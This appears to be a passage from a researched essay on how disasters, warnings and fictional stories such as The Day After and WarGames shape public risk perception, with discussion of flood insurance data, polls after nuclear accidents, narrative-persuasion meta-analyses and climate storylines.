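The same reasoning helps explain why warnings have less effect. People who oppose nuclear power would probably warn about it whether reactors were dangerous or not, so a sceptical listener learns little from their warnings. A warning is better evidence if it comes from someone who would have kept quiet if the danger had been small, such as an engineer criticising her own employer. Even then, the listener has to know enough about the engineer to realise this.

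Almost everyone learns about a nuclear accident from other people rather than firsthand. Kasperson and colleagues described how scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on information about a danger and can make it seem larger or smaller. They called this the social amplification of risk, although it can also reduce concern. Their examples of risks that the public took too lightly include radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

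Experts can influence which risks the public hears about when they choose what to study. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that was also present in leaded petrol. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because people were worried about chemicals in them, although it knew that petrol emissions were a significant source of exposure. The public therefore heard from the start about the risk of cancer from tainted food and water, but not from the air.

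Kasperson and colleagues presented their account as a framework and left open whether it could predict which risks would cause alarm. This is a weakness because, after the fact, someone can describe any strong reaction as amplification and any weak one as the opposite.

### Surprise and the odds

A surprising event is more informative and easier to remember. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people remember an item better if it stands out from those around it, such as a number in a list of words. Strong emotion helps too. But vivid memories are not always accurate. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) reviewed research on memory and noted that people's accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001 became inconsistent within a year.

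Surprise also matters in a common model of learning, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed in the 1970s. In its simplest form, a person's expectation V changes in proportion to the gap between what happened and what they expected:

V(new) = V + a × (x − V)

Here x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a is the speed of learning. If people in a town put the chance of a serious flood at 1% a year and a is 0.1, a year without a flood barely changes their expectation, because it was already close to 0. A flood raises it to 10.9%. Each quiet year then reduces it by a tenth, so it is 4.2% after nine years and below 1% again after 23.

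If the true chance of a flood is 1%, people who learn this way are right on average over the centuries. But they slightly underestimate the danger most of the time, and greatly overestimate it for some years after each flood.

People behave in much the same way when they have to learn the odds in an experiment. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a series of choices between two options. They told half the students the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

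In one choice, which resembled a decision about insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who knew the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned from the buttons. In another choice, 64% of the students who knew the odds picked a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points over a 25% chance of winning 3, compared with 12% of the others. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. People tend to give rare events too much weight when someone describes the odds, and too little when they learn the odds for themselves.

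Much of the gap came from small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per choice, so many never saw the rare outcome, and 78% saw it less often than its true probability implied. In the insurance-like choice, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The average payoffs in the second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%.

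Some psychologists later argued that the students had weighed what they saw quite sensibly but had not seen enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that small samples are not the whole explanation. The dispute matters less for disasters than for theories of choice, because people can't enlarge their sample by observing more centuries. Someone who faces a 1% yearly chance of disaster has a 74% chance of living through 30 years without one. If one does happen in that time, their own record is one disaster in 30 years, more than three times the true rate.

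In the experiment, students who read a description gave the rare event too much weight, but they had the odds in front of them and no experience to weigh against them. Warnings may work less well outside the laboratory, where people hear a warning once and then live through many uneventful days. In experiments that combine description and experience, experience soon has more influence. When people repeatedly choose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they first prefer the certain loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they prefer the gamble.

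### Opinion after Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In polls, opposition to building new reactors rose from under half of West Germans before the accident to over four-fifths afterwards, and from about two-thirds of Americans to over three-quarters. These polls questioned different people each time, but in the Netherlands the psychologist Bas Verplanken questioned the same people before the accident and several times after it. Their attitudes to nuclear energy became more negative at first and then moved back towards where they had been.

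After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the polling association WIN-Gallup International (unrelated to the US company Gallup) surveyed over 34,000 people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. But the earlier figures came from asking people after the accident what they had thought before it, and some may have misremembered or adjusted their old view to fit their new one.

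Gallup avoided this problem in the United States because it happened to finish its annual energy survey a few days before the tsunami. In that survey 57% of Americans favoured nuclear power, and the same share did a year later. British opinion also changed little.

Nuclear power is a dreaded, unfamiliar technology, and the Fukushima accident was shown on live television, yet in some countries hardly anyone's view changed. One possible reason is that people saw little resemblance between the Japanese reactors and their own. Someone who blames the tsunami for the accident learns little from it about a reactor in Illinois, where a tsunami can't reach. Yet Germany reacted more strongly than almost any other country, although a tsunami can't reach Bavaria either. Its government had extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, but within months of the accident it passed a law to close them all by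 the end of 2022.

Politics probably explains the difference better than geography does. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party, and an important state election took place two weeks after the tsunami. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, many German organisations were ready to amplify the accident. But a comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations, such as West Germans' memories of the fallout from Chernobyl.

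### Road deaths after 11 September

People's behaviour after a disaster may reveal more than what they tell pollsters. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that 1,595 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because people drove instead of flying, about six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes.

Gigerenzer argues that after the September 11 attacks, Americans flew less, some of them drove instead, and more of them died in road crashes. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier, and in December it was still 12% lower. Before the attacks, driving had been growing by 0.9% a year, but it grew by about 3% in the 12 months after them. The increase was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Driving on those roads was 5.2% higher in the last three months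 of 2001 than in the same months of 2000.

To count the extra crashes, he took the monthly average for 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly above that average. From October 2001 to September 2002, fatal crashes exceeded this baseline every month, by 1,505 in total. There were about 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, which gives 1,595 extra deaths.

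Gigerenzer had published an earlier version covering only three months. A reply to it, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, suggested that he had committed the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. National totals for flying, driving and deaths can change together even if different people account for each change. There is no record of whether those who died would otherwise have flown.

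By his own figures, extra driving also doesn't seem to explain all the deaths. The United States had about 36,000 fatal crashes a year, so 1,505 more is an increase of about 4%. Driving rose by only about two percentage points more than usual, which would account for roughly 700 of the 1,505 at the normal rate of crashes.

Some of the remaining extra deaths may be due to stress or careless driving, since deaths per mile also rose in the last three months of 2001. New security checks had also made flying slower, so fear wasn't the only reason to avoid it. Estimates of the extra deaths in the first three months alone range from 353 to 1,018, depending on the baseline. Some Americans probably died because they or others were afraid to fly, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than its precision suggests.

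Spaniards reacted differently after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004. They took fewer trains for about two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer suggested that people didn't switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport. He also pointed out that Spaniards had lived with terrorism for decades, so one more attack may have surprised them less.

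### How long it lasts

The increase in driving lasted about a year. By the winter of 2002–3, traffic on rural interstates was slightly lower than a year earlier, and the number of fatal crashes had returned to normal.

Floods provide better evidence of how fear fades, because they happen often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of them. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) used US flood insurance records from an 18-year period with 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy this insurance, and the federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. A rise in purchases after a flood is therefore a reasonable sign that people think another flood is more likely.

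Flood insurance purchases rose after a flood to a peak about 9% above their usual level and then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. When the same community flooded again, purchases followed the same pattern. Homeowners did not seem to be learning how much floods cost, because they reacted as strongly to cheap floods as to expensive ones.

Homeowners had little reason to change their estimate of the odds after a flood, because most communities had decades of flood records and a public map of the areas at risk. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, a rate of 10% a year. One more flood the next year raises the rate to 6 in 51, or about 12%. Someone who remembers only the past ten years, all of them dry, would raise their estimate from zero to about 10%. Gallagher found that homeowners behaved as if they gave recent floods much more weight than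 old ones. A model in which they used the full 50-year record did not fit the data.

People may also have bought insurance because of what they saw on television. Purchases rose in places that had not flooded but received the same local channels as places that had. The rise was about a third as large as in the flooded places, and the effect lasted six years. Local stations broadcast three times as many stories about floods when a disaster struck their area. Viewers reacted about equally whether the flood was near or far, and whether or not the flooded town had a flood history like their own. If they had been using the news to work out their own risk, a flood in a similar town should have mattered more.

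Some of the decline occurred not through forgetting but because people who had seen the flood moved away and others who had not seen it moved in. Purchases returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, which fits this explanation, but the records do not identify individual households.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher (2014) contrasted floods, which a community experiences over decades, with a group of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. An earlier study had found that people reacted to the cancer cases much as they would if they had used all the evidence. People seem to have more difficulty using information from long ago, even when a map summarises it. A flood's temporary effect on insurance purchases is also small compared with the number of people who never buy insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than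 two-thirds of US properties exposed to flooding are uninsured.

Fanta and colleagues looked for the same pattern over a much longer period, in what is now the Czech Republic. They studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods, and measured how high each one stood above the nearest watercourse. In the 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements higher up than before, but in the next 25 years they returned to about the earlier height. The researchers concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

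The settlement data don't clearly support that conclusion. The researchers compared the region around the Vltava, whose floods they were studying, with a control area. New settlements moved uphill in both, but much more in the control area. If fear of the Vltava was the cause, the effect should have been larger near the river. News of the floods may have reached the control area, or something else may have changed at the same time.

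Overall, the share of new settlements inside flood zones also did not clearly differ before and after floods. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered the danger but accepted it because they needed water every day or because the safer land was already taken.

Support for nuclear power in Japan has recovered since the Fukushima accident, though forgetting is only one possible reason. In polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, opponents of restarting the country's reactors outnumbered supporters for over a decade, but in February 2023, 51% supported restarting them and 42% opposed it. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, so people had a new reason to want reactors even if they remembered the accident clearly.

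Disasters don't explain every change in American opinion of nuclear power. Support was stable after Fukushima but fell to 44% in 2016, the lowest Gallup had recorded, without a new accident. Gallup suggested that low energy prices had made nuclear power seem less necessary. By 2025 support had risen to 61%.

### What outlasts attention

Laws and organisations can keep a response going after people have stopped thinking about the disaster. Americans' extra driving after 11 September lasted a year, but the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created that November, still screens passengers. In March 1933 an earthquake in Long Beach, California, destroyed many school buildings after the children had gone home. A month later the state passed the Field Act, which set strict rules for building public schools and still applies. After a North Sea flood killed over 1,800 people in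 the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch government spent decades building dams and storm barriers.

Such rules can also survive a change in public opinion. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late, under the law it had passed after Fukushima. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

The response to Three Mile Island lasted too. In 1979 the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and works to improve training. In 1980 the government began to require emergency plans for the area around each reactor. On Long Island, the county refused to take part in evacuation planning for the new Shoreham plant because it believed residents could not get away in time. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost it over $5 billion and had never operated commercially.

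But rules and organisations need people to maintain them, and those people can lose interest too. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the White House set up a pandemic preparedness office in the National Security Council, then disbanded it in 2018 and moved its staff to other teams. The US government distributed tens of millions of masks from its emergency stockpile during the influenza pandemic of 2009, and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. Gallagher notes that US law requires many owners of new buildings in high-risk flood zones to have flood insurance, but that the authorities do not widely enforce it. About 97% of homeowners who have the insurance bought it by choice.

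Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time or renewing it automatically, so that homeowners who bought it after a flood would stay insured unless they canceled. This would not help everyone, because most policies cost 30% to 40% more than the expected damage, and some people buy them in response to a flood that has little to do with their own risk.

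## Can a story about a disaster that has not happened change minds?

A film about nuclear war can show viewers what one would be like, but they know its events are invented, so it is not evidence that one is coming. It may still change how likely they think a war is, because it gives them something to picture. In the model by Bordalo and colleagues, people judge a danger partly by how easily they can imagine it. The film can also remind viewers of a danger they already believe in. Psychologists use the term "narrative persuasion" for a change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions caused by following a story.

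### Absorption and counter-arguing

The best-known explanation of how stories persuade is transportation, or absorption in a story. A transported reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing their surroundings. In 2000 the psychologists Green and Brock published a questionnaire that measures transportation by asking readers whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

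In several experiments, people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed the readers were, the more closely their beliefs matched the story afterwards, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

Absorption may help a story persuade readers by making them less likely to argue against it. Someone listening to a speech in favour of disarmament can object to each claim, but this takes attention and a reason to object. An absorbed reader has little attention to spare and may not notice that the story makes a claim. Green and Brock tested this by asking readers to mark anything in the story that seemed false, and absorbed readers marked fewer passages.

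This result may mean that absorption stops people from noticing flaws, or that noticing flaws stops them from becoming absorbed. Similarly, readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock partly addressed this problem in their last experiment by giving some readers a task that distracted them from the plot. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs matched the story less closely. So absorption probably affects beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so by reducing objections. Green and Appel's (2024) overview of later research also discusses mental imagery and emotion, either of which could change beliefs without reducing objections.

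### How large the effects are

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest broad meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It covers films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, and includes 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants, from research that appeared between 2009 and 2020. In 63 of the comparisons, some people got a story and others got nothing or something unrelated.

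The table shows how far the stories moved people in the intended direction, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 means that the average person who got the story scored higher than about 62% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
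| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

The estimate in the priorities row matters most for dangers that people believe in but rank low, and it is one of the least certain. Only four studies measured how important people considered the issue, and together they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or larger. The true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on beliefs. Salience was not one of the six outcomes.

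The averages may also be too high for stories that people come across in ordinary life. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people typically watched or listened in more natural settings, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. Shen, Sheer and Li combined 25 studies of stories about health and found a similarly small effect, a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones didn't, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to warn the public with a written scenario.

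Few of these studies were about catastrophes. Most of the stories that Rahmani and colleagues examined dealt with health or prejudice against groups such as migrants, and the effects on prejudice were somewhat larger than the rest. The closest evidence on risk perception comes from environmental messages. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories significantly increased both risk perception and the intention to act, and that the effect on risk perception was larger when the stories were on video.

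It is less clear that stories persuade better than plain information. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. On average the story did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. In an earlier meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. The timing of measurement probably matters too, given the gap between stories and statistics that Graeber and colleagues found after a single day.

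Almost all the studies that measured the effect of the same film or drama both early and late found that it declined, although in some cases part of it remained after more than a year. Across all the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.27 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited between a week and two years, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two averages come from different studies, with different stories and audiences, so comparing them may not show how much a particular story's effect fades.

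### People choose what they watch

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would get the story. Outside experiments, people who buy a ticket to a film about climate disaster may already worry about the climate. Because of this selection problem, the film may have had no effect even if its viewers are more worried than other people afterwards.

Random assignment makes the people who see a film similar, on average, to those who don't. But if everyone assigned to the film has to watch it, the experiment includes people who would never have chosen it and can't show how many people it would have attracted. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that attracting an audience may be the main advantage of stories, since participants tend to enjoy them more than lectures on the same subject. None of the experiments in their sample compared a story with a non-narrative message while letting people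 refuse to watch.

One way to keep some of that choice is to randomise an invitation. Suppose researchers invite a random half of their sample to watch a disaster film. In the invited half, 50% watch it and 34% are very worried the next week. In the other half, 10% watch it anyway and 30% are very worried. The invitation raised viewing by 40 percentage points and worry by 4, so the estimated effect on people who watched because of the invitation is

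(34 − 30) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 10 percentage points

This assumes that the invitation worried people only by getting them to watch.

In a newer design, researchers first ask people what they would like to watch. They then let a random group choose freely and assign everyone else to the film or an alternative. Because they know what the assigned viewers preferred, they can estimate the film's effect separately for people who would have chosen it and people who would have avoided it.

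Neither design works for a film that the whole country has already seen. The best option then is usually to interview the same people before and after, and compare the change among viewers with the change among non-viewers:

effect = (viewers after − viewers before) − (non-viewers after − non-viewers before)

If the share who worry rises from 40% to 55% among viewers and from 30% to 40% among non-viewers, the film's estimated effect is 5 percentage points. This calculation accounts for viewers being more worried to begin with, but it assumes that the 10-point rise among non-viewers would have happened without the film. If newspaper coverage of the film caused that rise, the estimate leaves out most of the film's effect.

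### The Day After

The most closely studied disaster film is *The Day After*, which the US network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, including more than half of American adults. It was the most-watched television film up to that time. The large audience made self-selection less of a concern than usual, but few people who missed the film could have avoided hearing about it.

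Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for the film. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, he wanted to make Americans talk and think about nuclear war and decide what to do about it. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, hoped the film would do more and organised viewing parties and vigils. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules for distraught patients. Overpeck reports that the telephone hotlines set up for upset viewers stayed mostly quiet.

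Opinions about policy hardly changed. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys, taken before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and found that it did not transform people's views of defence, armaments or nuclear war. Support for President Reagan, whom the freeze movement opposed, unexpectedly rose. It may have risen because George Shultz, his secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film and presented the administration's policy as the way to prevent what viewers had just seen.

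A survey taken the same night can't detect opinions that form over the following days, as people talk to friends or read the newspapers. But the researchers also looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

Researchers who asked about more than policy found larger effects. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They thought they had less chance of surviving one and were less keen to survive it. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they intended to act, especially if they had seen the film.

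Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to the film's impact. That is plausible, but other news could also explain the changes. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and both viewers and non-viewers would have heard about it. The film is a more convincing explanation for the increase in intention to act, because that increase was larger among viewers.

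For a 1985 paper, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also interviewed people before and after the broadcast. They too found clearer effects on people's attention to nuclear war and feelings about it than on their opinions about arms policy.

National polls show a similar pattern, though they can't isolate the film's effect. Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), compares polls from before and after the broadcast. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in early December, after the broadcast. The polls showed no sign that people thought nuclear war had become more likely. But in a December survey, 18% named it as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year, while 52% named the economy.

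If the film contributed to that rise, it made people rank nuclear war as a higher priority without making them much more afraid of it. The figure comes from a single survey taken two weeks after the Soviet walkout, which could explain the rise just as well. Powell also compared polls with different wording, so small changes are hard to interpret.

The film may have had little effect on worry because worry was already widespread. By September 1983, 86% of people worried about nuclear war at least a little. In a *Newsweek* poll in autumn 1981, 47% said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they thought and worried about it often. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people also avoid thinking about the risks of AI. The poll is better evidence for this than their examples from cancer care, because it concerns a catastrophe that could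 kill everyone at once.

People's existing politics also affected what they took from the film. A television news programme interviewed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would make people less complacent. Absorption in a story may stop people from arguing with a message they haven't noticed, but both families recognised the same message in this film, and everyone had heard what it was about from weeks of publicity.

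Little is known about how long the film's effects lasted. Six months later, a reporter spoke to high school students in New York and Chicago. One said nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then grown bored.

### Evidence from other stories

The best-studied climate film is *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after its release, 139 of whom had seen it. Among viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. The difference remained after he adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. But he surveyed people only after the release, and the adjustment can't remove differences he didn't measure,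 such as how much they had cared about the climate beforehand.

About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried. That is more direct evidence, though people are not always good at judging what has influenced them. Only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film in a cinema by then, and national opinion did not noticeably change.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues found that after seeing the film, cinema-goers were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and the film's ice age, which arrives within days, may have made such events seem far-fetched.

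*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, provides much weaker evidence because it came out just before the accident at Three Mile Island, leaving hardly any time to measure opinion in between. The film may have made the accident more frightening by giving people a ready-made picture of what was happening, but the accident also gave the film enormous publicity.

The film did influence at least one viewer. Overpeck reports that it gave Stoddard the idea for *The Day After*. A newspaper story may have contributed too. In February 1979, Florida's *St. Petersburg Times* ran a four-day fictional account of a nuclear explosion over the city. Webb (2019), in an article for the Arms Control Association, suggests that the association may have had an early role in *The Day After* because it helped with the newspaper story. A written scenario with few readers could reach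 millions if a screenwriter used it, but a survey of its readers would miss that effect.

There is less evidence about more recent stories. After the television series *Chernobyl* appeared in 2019, far more tourists visited the area around the ruined reactor. That shows interest in the place, but it is probably weak evidence about fear of nuclear power. About half of Americans favoured nuclear power in a Gallup poll two months before the series, and about half did in 2022.

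Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) follows a nuclear war minute by minute, starting with a surprise North Korean attack. In the film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), American officials have less than 20 minutes to respond to a single missile of unknown origin. Both reached large audiences, but as of late 2026 no one seems to have published a study comparing people's views before and after reading the book or watching the film. Sales and viewing figures can only show how many people a story might have affected.

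### Stories that reach officials

A film that fails to move public opinion could still matter if it changes the mind of one powerful person. Such effects are harder to establish, because researchers can't randomly assign a president to watch a film, and historians have only one presidency to examine.

The most famous claim concerns Reagan, who watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in another article called *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan's tone certainly changed. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and in January 1984 he gave a speech about what ordinary Russians and Americans had in common. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader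 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' medium-range missiles.

The rest of the diary entry, quoted at length in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, gives less support to the idea that the film changed Reagan's mind. He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast, he said publicly that people had learned nothing new from the film. He went ahead with the missiles in West Germany, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

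Overpeck, citing Reagan's memoirs, also reports that the film showed Reagan a nuclear war could not be won. But Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He had also announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, seven months before he saw the film. The film may have strengthened views he already held.

Other events that autumn pushed him in the same direction. The Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September, and in November its military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for preparations for a real attack. Reagan was also briefed on the American plan for nuclear war, and later wrote that the briefing had resembled the film in several ways. The film may have helped him picture what the briefing described. But the treaty came four years later, and Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was at least as responsible for it.

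Powell repeats a popular but probably false piece of evidence, the story that Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the arms negotiations. Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth and that the words came from a friend's letter.

The film also affected what officials did before it aired. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had started the war, and the film-makers refused. The administration then prepared its response to the broadcast, including Shultz's appearance. Officials evidently expected the film to change public opinion, and their efforts to counter it may be one reason it didn't.

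The case for *WarGames* is stronger, because the film led President Reagan to ask a specific question. In this 1983 thriller, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David on the weekend of its release in June. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, who pieced the story together decades later, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few days after seeing the film whether such a break-in was possible. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on the security of government computers.

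Experts had known about the danger for years. A panel led by the computer scientist Willis Ware had warned the Pentagon about it in 1970, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre in 1981. Ware had also advised the writers of *WarGames*. So the film mainly brought a known problem to the attention of someone who could order others to work on it. The directive might have come anyway, since real teenage hackers were in the news that summer.

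Members of Congress also watched a clip from the film at a hearing on computer crime in September 1983, and a House committee cited the film in a report on the first federal law against computer hacking, which passed in 1984. It is hard to say whether the film persuaded lawmakers or merely gave them a convenient example.

A crisis exercise is a story in which the participants make decisions as the plot unfolds. In June 2001 former officials and other public figures took part in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The country had about 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon ran short. The exercise ended with 16,000 simulated cases in 25 states, and the organisers projected that a million people could die. Some experts thought this too pessimistic because the organisers had assumed that each infected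 person would infect ten others, more than in many real outbreaks.

The participants described their experience to Congress that summer, and the organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on 20 September. That autumn the government decided to acquire enough vaccine for every American. Dark Winter may have given officials a clear idea of what they lacked, but its influence is impossible to isolate because the attacks of 11 September came nine days before Cheney's briefing, and letters containing anthrax soon began to kill people. The government had also ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise.

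Health workers were less convinced when the government tried to use the vaccine. In late 2002 it announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million of them so that they could respond safely to an attack. The vaccine had known side effects, many hospitals and staff doubted that an attack was likely, and fewer than 40,000 workers took it.

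## Do detailed scenarios inform people or mislead them?

An exercise like Dark Winter can show officials what a smallpox attack might involve, but not how likely one is. For some purposes, many climate scientists prefer descriptions without probabilities, because any probabilities they could offer would be unreliable.

In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) argue for using storylines, which must make physical sense but are not assigned a prior probability. In one example, from October 2011, heavy snow fell in the Swiss Alps. A warm front then brought rain and very moist air, the snow melted, and a mudflow blocked the only road into the Lötschen valley. To turn this into a storyline about the future, scientists can ask how the same weather would unfold in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture, and such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common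 in winter, when frozen ground can absorb less water. An engineer can see from this that the road needs protection, even without knowing how often such an event will happen.

Shepherd and colleagues give four reasons for using storylines. First, they think storylines can raise awareness, because people perceive and respond to risks as events rather than as probabilities. Second, storylines can help with decisions, because planners can start from something they need to protect, such as a water supply, and work backwards to the weather that would threaten it. Third, storylines can separate what scientists know well from what they don't. Scientists are confident that warmer air carries more moisture, but their models differ on how storm tracks will shift, so they can write one storyline for each plausible shift instead of averaging them into a future that no model predicts. Fourth, storylines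 can include events that the usual models miss, as weather models missed the Swiss flood.

*Event-based storylines to address climate risk* (Sillmann, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) compares storylines to the stress tests that emergency planners already use, in which they assume that a particular disaster has happened and check whether their arrangements would cope. After Storm Desmond brought unprecedented rain to parts of Britain in December 2015, the government gave the Met Office and the Environment Agency six weeks to find out whether its maps of extreme floods were still adequate.

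Rainfall records were too short to show how bad a rare storm could be, so the scientists searched thousands of simulated weather patterns. They found a 1% chance of regional rainfall 20% to 30% above the highest on record. Professional forecasters couldn't tell the simulated weather charts from real ones. The scientists then modelled the local flooding that Storm Desmond would have caused with 20% to 30% more rain. In the city of Carlisle, 20% more rain would have flooded only slightly more land than the real storm did, all within the area on the government's map. Results were similar in other high-risk places, and the government kept its maps.

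The scientists used this storyline to answer a specific question, and the answer was reassuring. The storyline also relied on a probability, because they used their simulations to decide how much rain to add.

### Little evidence about awareness

Researchers have argued that storylines make people more aware of a risk, but they have done little to test this. Shepherd and colleagues base the claim partly on a distinction in memory research between knowing facts and reliving events. A "1-in-1,000-year flood" is a fact, while a storyline is closer to an experience. They also point out that governments tend to build flood defences only after a flood.

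Shepherd and colleagues' main case is Hurricane Sandy, which flooded New York in 2012. From 1995, official reports and later studies had described how hypothetical storms would flood particular parts of the transport system. New York still opened a subway station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Sandy flooded it, and it stayed closed until 2017. But just before the storm, transport officials used the studies to decide which tunnels to clear of electrical signal equipment. Shepherd's team thinks this may be why most of the subway was running again within a week instead of a month.

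So the New York storylines seem to have led to cheap precautions but not expensive ones. They are weak evidence that storylines work better than probabilities, because no similar city received the same information as probabilities. They also provide little evidence about how storylines affect the public, because they reached officials.

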